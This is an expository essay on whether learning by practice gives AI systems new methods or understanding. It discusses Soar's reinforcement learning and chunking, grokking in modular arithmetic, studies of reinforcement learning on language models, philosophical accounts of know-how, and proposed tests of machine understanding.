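Several rules can contribute to an action's number. In an example from the manual, two rules give an action 2.3 and −1, for a total of 1.3. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and next chooses an action whose number is 0.5. The first action's total changes by 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045. Soar splits this change equally between the two rules, which now give 2.3225 and −0.9775. Nothing else about either rule changes, including the conditions in which it applies.

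Adjusting numbers can still change what an agent does over several moves. Another agent in the tutorial has a 3-unit water jug and a 5-unit one, and must end up with exactly 1 unit in the smaller jug. The programmer supplies 144 rules, one for each combination of contents and action, and sets all their numbers to 0. The agent receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the goal and nothing before that. At first it fills, empties and pours at random, but after about five runs its strategy is nearly optimal.

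The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small jug again and tops up the large one, which leaves 1 unit in the small jug. The reward comes only after the last move, but the Q′ in the formula passes it back to earlier moves. Once the final pour has a high value, the move before it gains value because it leads to the pour, and so on back to the first move.

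This agent has the same 144 rules as before, but it used to pour water about aimlessly and can now solve the problem, so it would be odd to say that it has merely become more certain. Its new skill is narrow, though, because each rule includes the sizes of the jugs. None of the rules would apply if someone swapped the 5-unit jug for a 4-unit one, and adjusting the numbers wouldn't help.

### Compiling an uncertain decision

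Chunking compiles the reasoning that Soar does in a substate into a rule, but according to Laird, only if the decisions made there are deterministic. This is because, according to Soar's documentation on chunking, a correct rule must produce exactly the result that the agent would have reached by reasoning through the problem again. If a decision depended partly on chance, the agent might have reached a different result.

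Suppose the left-right agent made its choice in a substate. It would go right 19 times in 20. If Soar compiled a rule on the one occasion when the agent went left, the rule would always send the agent left. The rule would also stop the agent from opening the substate again, where it could have tried going right and discovered its mistake.

Laird describes a plan to compile such decisions once the agent has enough experience to make the resulting rule very probably correct. The agent would then have to become more certain before it could compile a rule. Laird does not specify a threshold. With the uniform prior, a threshold of 95% would take 18 successes in a row, and 99% would take 98. Even then, the rule would fall short of the documentation's strict standard, because fresh reasoning might occasionally give a different result. Someone building a robot might well accept that risk in return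 for a faster decision.

The current documentation doesn't indicate that anyone has built this, and it is inconsistent about what Soar does now. The page on chunking says that Soar flags every action chosen at random, by numeric preferences or through reinforcement learning, and adds no rule that depends on one. But the reference page for Soar's *chunk* command lists the option to block such rules as "not yet enabled", and says that Soar currently allows them. Neither page describes a setting that waits for a certain number of successes. Running the left-right choice in a substate with chunking on would show which page is right.

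Soar can already combine the two kinds of learning in the opposite order. If an agent cannot decide between several actions, it may plan ahead in a substate and give each action a numerical rating. Laird explains that chunking can compile this evaluation into a new rule, with the rating as its starting value, and that reinforcement learning can then adjust the value as rewards come in. An agent could therefore learn a rule after brief planning, then improve its estimate of how good the action is over many attempts.

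### Can small adjustments produce a new method?

Neural networks have no separate store of rules. Training changes only their weights, usually a little at a time, so all their learning looks like adjusting numbers. Grokking is the easiest place to see whether these adjustments can also give a network a new method. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to correctly answer cases it has not seen.

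The discovery was partly an accident. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, then described the effect in small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They trained the networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2, just as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 6 comes after 5. It was given part of a table of results and had to fill in the rest.

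Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of it right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little progress for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to do as well.

During much of that time, from about step 100 to about step 100,000, the network's loss on the unseen half rose. Loss is high when a network gives the correct answers low probabilities. The network answered its training problems almost perfectly but seems to have been growing more confident in wrong answers to the unseen ones, so its confidence would have been a very misleading measure of progress.

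More training did not always help. On one of the more complicated operations, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised in the time available, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The amount of data also greatly affected how quickly networks generalised. On another task, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

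### The method that the network found

Power and colleagues could see when their networks generalised, but not what had changed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method a single-layer network had learned for addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the others right.

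The method treats addition as turning around a circle:

1. The network places each number at an angle. The number a goes to the angle w × a, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. If k is 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3.2 degrees apart.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The circle takes care of the wrapping around. For 60 + 70, the total is 130 places, which is one full turn and 17 places more, and 17 is the correct answer.
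3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does all this for several values of k at once and adds up the results.

A single circle would not separate the answers well. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(3.2°), or 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

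Nobody programmed any of this. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, but removing everything else slightly improved performance.

The researchers also tracked the method's growth by removing the circles' contribution at different points in training and measuring how much worse the network did. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000, its answers to the training problems came to depend increasingly on the circles, although its score on unseen pairs barely moved. That score jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual change, most of which the test did not detect.

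Weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, largely drove the shift to the new method, because the circles solve the problem with smaller weights than memorising needs. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something else that favours simpler solutions. But the division run in Power and colleagues' paper grokked without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the full explanation. One proposal is that irregularities in the training procedure can have a similar effect. The long delay isn't essential either, because with enough training data the scores on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

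In Soar, listing the rules shows whether learning changed a number or wrote a new rule. In this network, no single training step resembles writing a chunk. Yet the network began as something like LOOK-UP, with stored answers to particular questions, and ended as something like EQUATION. Small adjustments added up to a new procedure, and finding this out requires comparing how the network produced its answers before and after the change.

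### What a sudden jump does not show

A late jump in a test score is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has learned a new procedure. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, among other methods. Linear regression always predicts by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Training can improve the weights, but it cannot produce a new procedure like the circles.

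Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between the weights that suit the training data and those that suit new cases. A network whose weights are too large can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones until the weights shrink. This explains why improvement on new cases is delayed, but not what procedure the network learns.

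Networks can also learn different procedures for the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues showed that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a method they named the pizza instead of the one above, which they named the clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they also found both methods in one network. In the two-layer networks studied in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), different circles compete within each unit during training, and the random starting weights largely determine which one wins. The network then combines the remaining circles by something like a majority vote to produce its answer.

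These variations may share a common pattern. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues argue that transformers and simpler networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each remainder rules out some candidates, much as each circle does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar circles in a very different kind of system, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

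### Does practice give language models new abilities?

Language models practise on a far larger scale, through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The DeepSeek model improved greatly at competition mathematics through this training. It may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may have learned to solve reliably what it could already solve occasionally.

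Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to tell learning by practice apart from becoming more certain by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems before training, and afterwards always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, it solves about 5 problems before training and 60 afterwards. With 100 attempts at each, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving any given problem, so it would solve about 99 of them, while the trained model would still solve 60.

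The real results followed this pattern in a milder form. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend that range.

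A model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. In the American competition that researchers often use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, though, and when Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems, they usually found at least one with sound reasoning. Luck is also a poor explanation for their programming results, since a program rarely passes its tests by accident.

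But lucky correct answers can still distort the comparison. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on recent competition problems even with many attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those judgements were.

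The length and variety of the practice seem to matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model did well on some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original was weakest. Where it was already strong, extra training sometimes did little or nothing to widen the range of problems it could solve, which is closer to what Yue and colleagues found.

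The best evidence for a new ability comes from a more artificial experiment. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that they could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. They first taught the model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then made it better at problems that combined three or more. Practising single functions did not have this effect, and neither did training on correct solutions to the two-function problems. The model had apparently learned something general about combining functions. This goes further than the process in Anderson's account of human skill, which merges two particular steps into one.

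Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 20% of the time would solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test of a thousand. If practice on easier problems raised its reliability on each step to 90%, it would solve the problem 35% of the time. Practice would only have made each step more reliable, but the model could now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before. The water-jug agent similarly solved its problem without acquiring any new rules.

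So reinforcement learning seems able to do more than make existing abilities more reliable, though greater reliability may be most of what it produced in the models that Yue and colleagues tested. Much of this evidence comes from small, openly available models, and the much larger systems of 2026 may not gain new abilities and reliability in the same proportions.

All of these experiments depend on a reliable way to check answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This may be partly because open-ended tasks provide less practice with reliable feedback. A computer can check a million answers to arithmetic problems overnight, but researchers may need a year to find out that a research plan was bad. Developers can use ratings from people or other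 models instead, but the model then practises whatever the raters reward, and raters may prefer a plan that sounds good over one that would work.

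## Is a practised skill a kind of understanding?

A pupil who has done hundreds of subtractions can solve 500 − 127 almost without thinking. She crosses out the 0 in the tens column and writes a 9 above it, but she may not know why. One of the five hundreds breaks into ten tens, and one of those tens breaks into ten ones for the units column, which leaves nine tens. Her teacher probably explained this once, but her method works just as well without the explanation. Similarly, the borrowing rule that the Soar agent compiled would keep supplying digits even if someone deleted the reasoning steps that produced it.

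Losing the reason matters when the sums change. In base 8, the columns stand for ones, eights and sixty-fours. Borrowing a sixty-four gives eight eights, and borrowing one of those for the ones column leaves a 7 where the 0 was. A pupil who remembered the reason could work this out, but one who has only the habit will write 9, which isn't a digit in base 8, and get 373 instead of 351. Whether she understands borrowing depends partly on what kind of knowledge a skill is, which philosophers have argued about since the 1940s.

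### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that his colleagues had paid too much attention to facts and too little to skills. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle argues that even if the bad player thought of the right maxim at the right moment, he might not see that it was the right one, or might not see how to apply it.

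Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, psychologists including John Anderson later appealed to this distinction in their own work. Ryle's main argument for it is a regress:

1. Suppose that nobody can act intelligently without first considering some relevant truth, such as a maxim.
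2. Considering a truth is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. The bad player may pick a maxim that doesn't fit the position.
3. So to consider the maxim intelligently, he would first have to consider another truth, about which maxims to use.
4. That would require a further truth, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a more everyday version of the argument. To follow instructions for putting in a screw, a person needs to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge were another set of instructions, the person would need to know how to follow those too. So at some point, people must be able to do things without instructions.

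Anderson's theory of skill addresses this problem because the general rules that carry out a learner's instructions run without needing instructions of their own. This fits Ryle's conclusion that a skill cannot consist entirely of stated facts.

On Ryle's view, a machine's inability to explain what it does is only weak evidence that it lacks understanding. He points out that we judge chefs by their cooking, and that giving good advice takes further abilities, such as putting a method into words. But he doesn't think flawless performance is enough to show understanding. A circus seal can learn a complicated trick through drill, which produces habits that need no intelligence. Ryle distinguishes drill from training, which teaches people to judge their own performance and correct their mistakes.

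By this standard, the pupil has a skill if she checks her answer by adding 127 back on and notices when the total isn't 500. If she never notices a mistake, she has a habit like the seal's. The compiled rule in Soar is a clear case of drill, since it only supplies a digit. An agent that also had rules for checking its sums might count as trained, even if it couldn't describe those rules.

Ryle also thinks that knowing a fact takes some skill. Suppose someone can recite a list of road distances that includes Oxford to Henley. If they learn how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley and still cannot say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle says that they no longer really know the distance they recite. LOOK-UP is much like this, since it can only print the distances in its table.

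### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

In 2001, the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, against Ryle, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way of doing it. On their view, Mary knows how to make pasta if there is some recipe she knows to be a way for her to make pasta. Their case rests partly on grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is clearly knowing a fact.

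Critics such as Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, think this gives us no reason to take the proposal seriously. English may also be a poor guide, since in French Marie "sait nager", literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how".

Stanley and Williamson have a better answer to the regress. They argue that only intentional actions require knowing how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red, but she doesn't deliberately consider it first, so there is no earlier step for her to perform well or badly. This seems to stop the regress as Ryle first states it. Ryle's defenders reply that even automatic uses of knowledge can be intelligent or stupid, as when one maxim rather than another comes to a chess player's mind.

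The bad chess player is a harder problem, because he seems to know all the facts and still lacks the skill. The usual modern example is swimming. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells you, correctly, that you could swim that way too. You now know that this is a way for you to swim, but you would still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that you don't know this fact in the right way, which they call a practical mode of presentation. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem, and other critics find the idea obscure.

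The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify what it means to represent a task practically by comparing the representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular machine can perform. Knowing a way of swimming practically would mean representing it as a combination of movements you can already make. This is less mysterious, but it also gives Ryle much of what he wanted, because nobody could have this kind of factual knowledge without being able to make the movements.

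On either view, a machine that performs well but cannot explain itself might therefore know how to do its task. Soar's compiled rule is a set of instructions that the agent can execute, which is close to Pavese's idea of representing a task practically. For Stanley and Williamson, though, the agent would also have to know that this is a way for it to subtract, which again raises the question of whether machines have beliefs. That question doesn't arise for the pupil, who knows how to subtract in base 10 and knows that her method works, but doesn't know why it works.

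### Experts who stop following rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that having no reasons to give could be a sign of expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother described five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules that anyone could apply, such as changing up at ten miles an hour. With experience, she also notices more of the situation, such as the sound of the engine. An expert changes gear when it feels right and, on their account, applies no rule at all.

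This differs from Anderson's theory, in which practice makes rules faster and harder to state but leaves them in place. As evidence for his own view, Dreyfus often cited a study of American air force instructors who taught trainee pilots a fixed order for scanning their instruments. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in simulated flights, the instructors did not follow that order themselves. Dreyfus also described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

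The eye movements are good evidence that experts can be wrong about their own methods. However, a more complicated rule could still have guided the instructors' eyes without their knowing it. Kaplan's games suggest that he did not need to reason in words, but they do not rule out quick, unconscious calculation.

Dreyfus's expert responds to differences between situations that would defeat a beginner's rule, so following a rule without knowing the reasons for it is not enough for expertise. The pupil who writes 9 in base 8 misses such a difference, and seems more like a beginner who has learned to apply a rule very fast. Dreyfus aimed his argument mainly at programs made of explicit rules, as most artificial intelligence programs were at the time. Part of it does not apply to neural networks, because nobody writes rules for them, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless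 they had human bodies and needs.

### Hills on understanding why

Dreyfus's expert may know exactly what to do and have nothing to say about why it works. For the philosopher Alison Hills, that would be a serious gap. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she argues that understanding why something is so requires "cognitive control" of the explanation, meaning that you can use it in your own thinking instead of merely accepting it. Suppose that p is the thing to be explained and q is the reason for it. Someone who understands why p can, in the right circumstances:

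- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude that p from the information that q
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give q′ as the explanation when told that p′

In the subtraction, p stands for the 0 becoming a 9, and q for a hundred breaking into ten tens, one of which goes to the units. In base 8, p′ stands for the 0 becoming a 7, and q′ for a sixty-four breaking into eight eights. The pupil could perhaps follow her teacher's explanation if she heard it again, but she lacks the other five abilities. So she does not understand why her method works, however quickly she uses it. The compiled rule has none of the six abilities.

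This account also defines understanding by abilities, but it requires the ability to explain and infer, so it sets a stricter standard than Ryle's for machines that give no explanations. By this standard, a chess program that beats every human player but produces only moves would not understand why its moves are good. A language model does far better, because it can explain the 9 in its own words and can often work out the 7. If understanding consists only of the abilities on the list, it is hard to see what such a model would still lack on this topic. Anyone persuaded by Block's look-up machine will want to know how the model produces its explanations before crediting it with understanding.

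Sullivan (2018) objects that the abilities on such lists do not make understanding a form of knowing how, because ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same kind of abilities. As Morita (2024) describes the argument, people have to use the abilities Hills lists to know propositions at all. The objection is partly right, since a child who could draw no conclusions from "the wiring caused the fire" would hardly know it. But a child who knows it only because a parent said so may fail on a similar case, such as whether a damaged phone charger is dangerous. The abilities that involve similar cases, p′ and q′, therefore seem to go beyond what it takes to know one fact.

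### Stuart on skill and credit

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart holds that someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for gaining those skills. A pianist, for example, understands what can be done with a piano.

The ability to find a tumour in an X-ray is a skill in this sense, unlike the ability to see the X-ray, because it is specific to a task, comes from deliberate practice and is partly under conscious control. Stuart also rejects the philosopher John Bengson's view that pragmatic understanding is an intellectual grasp of how each step in a method leads to the next. A four-year study of ecologists found that their skills often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit, and it would be odd to say that the ecologists understood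 nothing until then.

Stuart denies that current algorithms have this understanding, because they are not responsible for what they can do. On his account, responsibility requires awareness of what one's actions will cause and control over them. When AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produces a structure, it does not know what a protein is, because nothing connects its symbols to real objects. It also has no purposes or intentions that could guide an action. Stuart notes that these claims are controversial and relies on what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI. He adds that grasping an explanation usually takes skill, so in many cases algorithms cannot understand why things happen either. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold can still understand protein folding, because its scientists supply the responsibility that the program lacks.

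On this account, the pupil and the Soar agent could have exactly the same rule, but only the pupil would have some pragmatic understanding of borrowing in base 10, even if she doesn't know why it works. This is because she practised on purpose and can decide when to use her method, whereas the agent compiled its rule automatically.

Stuart writes that abilities can be programmed but skills cannot. This is a weaker objection to recent systems, which acquire many of their abilities through practice that nobody scripts in detail. DeepSeek's model, for example, began to check its own work without examples to copy. Stuart can reply that the model did not practise intentionally, but then his argument depends almost entirely on responsibility, which seems more relevant to who deserves praise than to who understands. If the pupil woke up one morning able to explain borrowing in any base, she would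 deserve no credit for it, but a sensible teacher would still accept that she understood it.

Stuart worries that without this requirement, calculators and telescopes would count as understanding too, because their abilities far exceed ours. But requiring breadth might exclude them equally well, since a telescope that shows Saturn clearly cannot use what it shows for anything else.

### When a model explains its own actions

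Unlike the seal or the chess program, language models will explain almost anything they do. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether those explanations are closely related to the models' success. The study mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model looked at measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

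One task was to speed up ten small programs by giving hints to the compiler that translates them for the processor. The model received data on how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle, how often it failed to find data in its fast cache memory, and how often it wrongly predicted which way the program would branch. These are only indirect signs of what slows a program down. The other task was to adjust the training settings of a small image-classifying neural network. The model received the network's errors and the size of its weight changes, which show much more directly whether training is going well.

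Chacón Sartori scored actions and explanations separately. The action success rate is the share of changes that improved the result, whatever the model gave as its reason. The abductive success rate is the share of hypotheses that matched what happened to the measurements. If the model claims that smaller weight adjustments will steady the training, and the measurements do become steadier, the hypothesis counts as correct. ("Abductive" refers to reasoning from effects back to likely causes.)

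| | Compiler task | Neural network task |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to choose from | 12 | 24 |
| Actions that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Explanations that matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |

In the compiler task, actions did better than explanations by 31 percentage points. In the neural network task, they did worse by 30.

The model made a program named jacobi-2d slightly faster but gave the wrong explanation. It proposed vectorisation, which makes the processor handle several numbers with one instruction, and predicted that this would reduce cache misses. The rate of cache misses stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. Chacón Sartori suspects that the gain came from something the counters did not measure, such as the processor fetching data earlier or running more instructions in parallel.

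The neural network task is the opposite case. By the third round, the network had switched to stochastic gradient descent, a different training method, and its training had become unstable. The model correctly identified the switch as the cause, and the measurements supported this diagnosis. It then capped the size of the weight adjustments, a standard remedy, but the network's loss on images held back from training rose 52%, from 0.77 to 1.17. Going back to the earlier method would have been an obvious alternative.

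### Acting because of an explanation

Chacón Sartori proposes that a system understands only if it meets three conditions. Its reasoning must be coherent, meaning consistent with itself. Its explanations must be grounded, meaning that they match the causes at work as far as anyone can observe them. And it must act as it does because of those explanations. Philosophers already place a condition like the third on knowledge. A juror who has heard excellent evidence that a defendant is guilty, but votes to convict because she dislikes his face, does not know that he is guilty.

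By this standard, the model had only coherence in the compiler task, but had both coherence and grounding in the neural network task. Chacón Sartori contrasts the model with a master craftsman, who acts well from long experience but cannot explain how, whereas the model always has an explanation.

The craftsman is a problem for the standard, however, because he counts as having the right basis for his actions but has no explanation. The standard defines that basis as a link from explanation to action. If experience can also be a basis, a language model's training might be one too. Otherwise, the craftsman fails all three parts of the standard, which Ryle and Dreyfus would regard as absurd. The practised pupil raises the same problem, because she acts from her training and no longer has the explanation that once justified it.

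The experiment also does not measure the link between explanation and action. In the neural network task, 90% of explanations were correct and 60% of actions succeeded, so between 50% and 60% of rounds had both. These averages would fit a case where every round with a wrong explanation failed, which would suggest that explanations mattered a great deal, but they would also fit one where every such round succeeded. A more direct test would be to replace the model's hypothesis with a different one before the model chooses an action, and check whether the choice changes.

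### How far to trust the result

Chacón Sartori argues that the pattern depends on how much the model can observe. With poor signals, it falls back on rules of thumb from its training, which often work for reasons it cannot observe. When the signals are good, it can tell from them what is wrong, but choosing a remedy is harder. This is plausible, but the only two tasks tested also differed in other ways. The neural network task had twice as many options, and people have had decades to settle on compiler advice. Nobody varied what the model could observe while keeping the rest the same. Chacón Sartori suggests doing so by blurring the measurements in the neural network task.

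The scores for explanations are only a proxy, and Chacón Sartori estimates that they could be off by 10 to 15 points. Even an error of 15 points would leave the two gaps with opposite signs, at 16 and −15. Errors that favour one task are more worrying. In the compiler task, a correct hypothesis about early fetching of data could easily go unconfirmed, because none of the three counters measures early fetching. In the neural network task, a model may sometimes have been correct just by describing the figures in its prompt. For example, if the prompt shows a spike in the gradients, it does not take much insight to say that the spike is making training unstable.

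The action scores have problems too. The best speed-up for jacobi-2d was a factor of 1.0127, so a program that took 10 seconds would take about 9.87. Chacón Sartori repeated the compiler runs 20 times and kept other programs from competing for the processor, which would reduce random variation in the timings. But if any speed-up counted as a success, a change that did nothing would succeed about half the time by chance, which makes a score of 72% less impressive.

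In a side experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, average action success was only 33% with five rounds visible and 20% with ten. Chacón Sartori doesn't reconcile these figures with the 72%. The neural network task is described as having ten rounds, with no mention of repeats, so 60% and 90% may simply be six and nine rounds out of ten.

The mismatch may also depend on how a model is set up. When the models reasoned for longer, mismatches fell from 50% to 20% of cases, though the programs were no faster.

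If larger studies confirm the dissociation, a good explanation would be weak evidence that a model can act well, and a successful action would be weak evidence that the model's stated reason is correct. The models might still understand something, since doctors can understand diseases they cannot cure. Chacón Sartori replies that a good doctor knows when she cannot treat a patient and refers him to someone else, whereas the model prescribes with the same confidence every time. That would be an important difference, but the study reports no measure of confidence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people also invent reasons for their own choices, so if understanding strictly required actions to follow from explanations, people would often fail to qualify too.

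Philosophers also discuss people who succeed but wrongly explain their success. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates her unconscious habit of tapping on the packet. Almost everyone agrees that Susie can annoy Joe but doesn't know how to. The model in the compiler task did better than Susie if, as Chacón Sartori believes, the change it chose was what made the program faster.

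Naval surgeons once gave sailors lemons for scurvy because they thought acid cured it. They knew how to treat the disease but did not understand why the treatment worked, and the same theory led them to prescribe vinegar, which does nothing for scurvy.

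## What tests of machine understanding have been proposed?

Naval surgeons could cure scurvy with lemons without knowing why lemons worked. An examiner who only counted recovered sailors would have missed this gap in their understanding, but could have found it by asking why lemons worked, or by taking the lemons away and asking for a substitute. Researchers who design tests for machines also have to decide which questions to ask, how many to ask, and what a pass would prove.

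### Models of a phenomenon

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) calls the thing to be understood a phenomenon, which can be any process, object or state of affairs. A phenomenon has elements with relations such as cause and effect or part and whole. Inward relations connect the elements with one another, such as the link between a refrigerator's compressor and the cold. Outward relations connect them with the rest of the world, such as the link between the cold and how long milk keeps.

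An agent's models are whatever information it can use to predict, plan around, explain or re-create a phenomenon. Its understanding grows as the models become more accurate and represent more of the phenomenon's elements. That understanding can be uneven. A repairer may have excellent models of the inside of a refrigerator but poor models of food, while the reverse may be true of a cook.

Because this account is model-based, behaviour is only evidence of understanding. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) criticise two common ways of reasoning about that evidence. Some people assume that a machine must understand any task it can do. Others assume that machines cannot understand, so any task a machine can do must not require understanding. Both groups decide the question without examining the machine. Thórisson and Kremelberg argue that an agent can succeed by blindly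 following instructions, and can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding, as when a swimming coach who understands swimming cannot swim because of a broken arm.

### Four tests on one machine

No single kind of task is decisive, so the group proposes four: prediction, goal achievement, explanation and re-creation. *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) illustrates them with logic gates, the small circuits computers are built from. An AND gate is on only when both its inputs are on.

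The safety circuit of a workshop press can work the same way. Suppose the motor runs only if the guard is down and someone is pressing the button, and that it takes two seconds to respond to any change.

An examiner can test prediction forwards or backwards in time. If the guard is down and the operator is pressing the button at second 5, the motor will be running at second 7. If the motor is running at second 7, both conditions held at second 5. If it is not running, then at second 5 the guard was up, nobody was pressing the button, or both. A good answer lists all three possibilities and gives a confidence for each. Bieger and Thórisson recommend testing a larger device piece by piece, because failure on one big question does not show what is missing.

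To test goal achievement, the examiner might ask the system to have the motor running at second 10 but not before second 9. The system controls the button and can only watch the guard. It has to start pressing no earlier than second 7 and still be pressing at second 8. If somebody else lifts the guard at second 8, nobody could succeed, so the failure should not count against the system.

To test explanation, the examiner asks why the motor started. If the guard has been down all morning and the operator has just pressed the button, the system should name the button. If the operator has taped the button down and then lowers the guard, the system should name the guard. The circuit is the same in both cases, but a different change started the motor. A printout of everything the system has stored would not count as an explanation, because the system has to select what matters. The examiner can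 also ask for more detail or change the situation. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking a system that claims to know tennis how it would play in microgravity.

For re-creation, the examiner takes away the AND gate and supplies one OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on, and three NOT gates, which turn on into off and off into on. The system has to work out that "both conditions hold" means the same as "it is not true that either condition fails":

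motor = NOT ((NOT guard down) OR (NOT button pressed))

Bieger and Thórisson give the example of re-creating an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates. The re-creation need not be physical. They cite the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and point out that Feynman created models of the universe rather than universes.

### What could pass without understanding

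Thórisson and colleagues consider prediction the crudest of the four tests, because a system can often pass it using correlations alone. If a warning lamp is lit whenever the motor is running, a system can predict the motor from the lamp without knowing about the guard or the button. The same system would do badly at goal achievement, because switching on the lamp does not start the motor.

Goal achievement therefore gives better evidence that a system has the causes right, but a system can also reach goals by tricks, such as memorising that pressing at second 8 wins this task. For this reason, Thórisson and colleagues regard explanation as a stronger requirement, and re-creation as perhaps the strongest.

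With the press, though, explanation and re-creation are also easy to fake. A system could pass the explanation test by always naming whatever changed last. It could pass the re-creation test by copying the OR-and-NOT circuit from a textbook, or by trying every way of wiring four gates until one worked.

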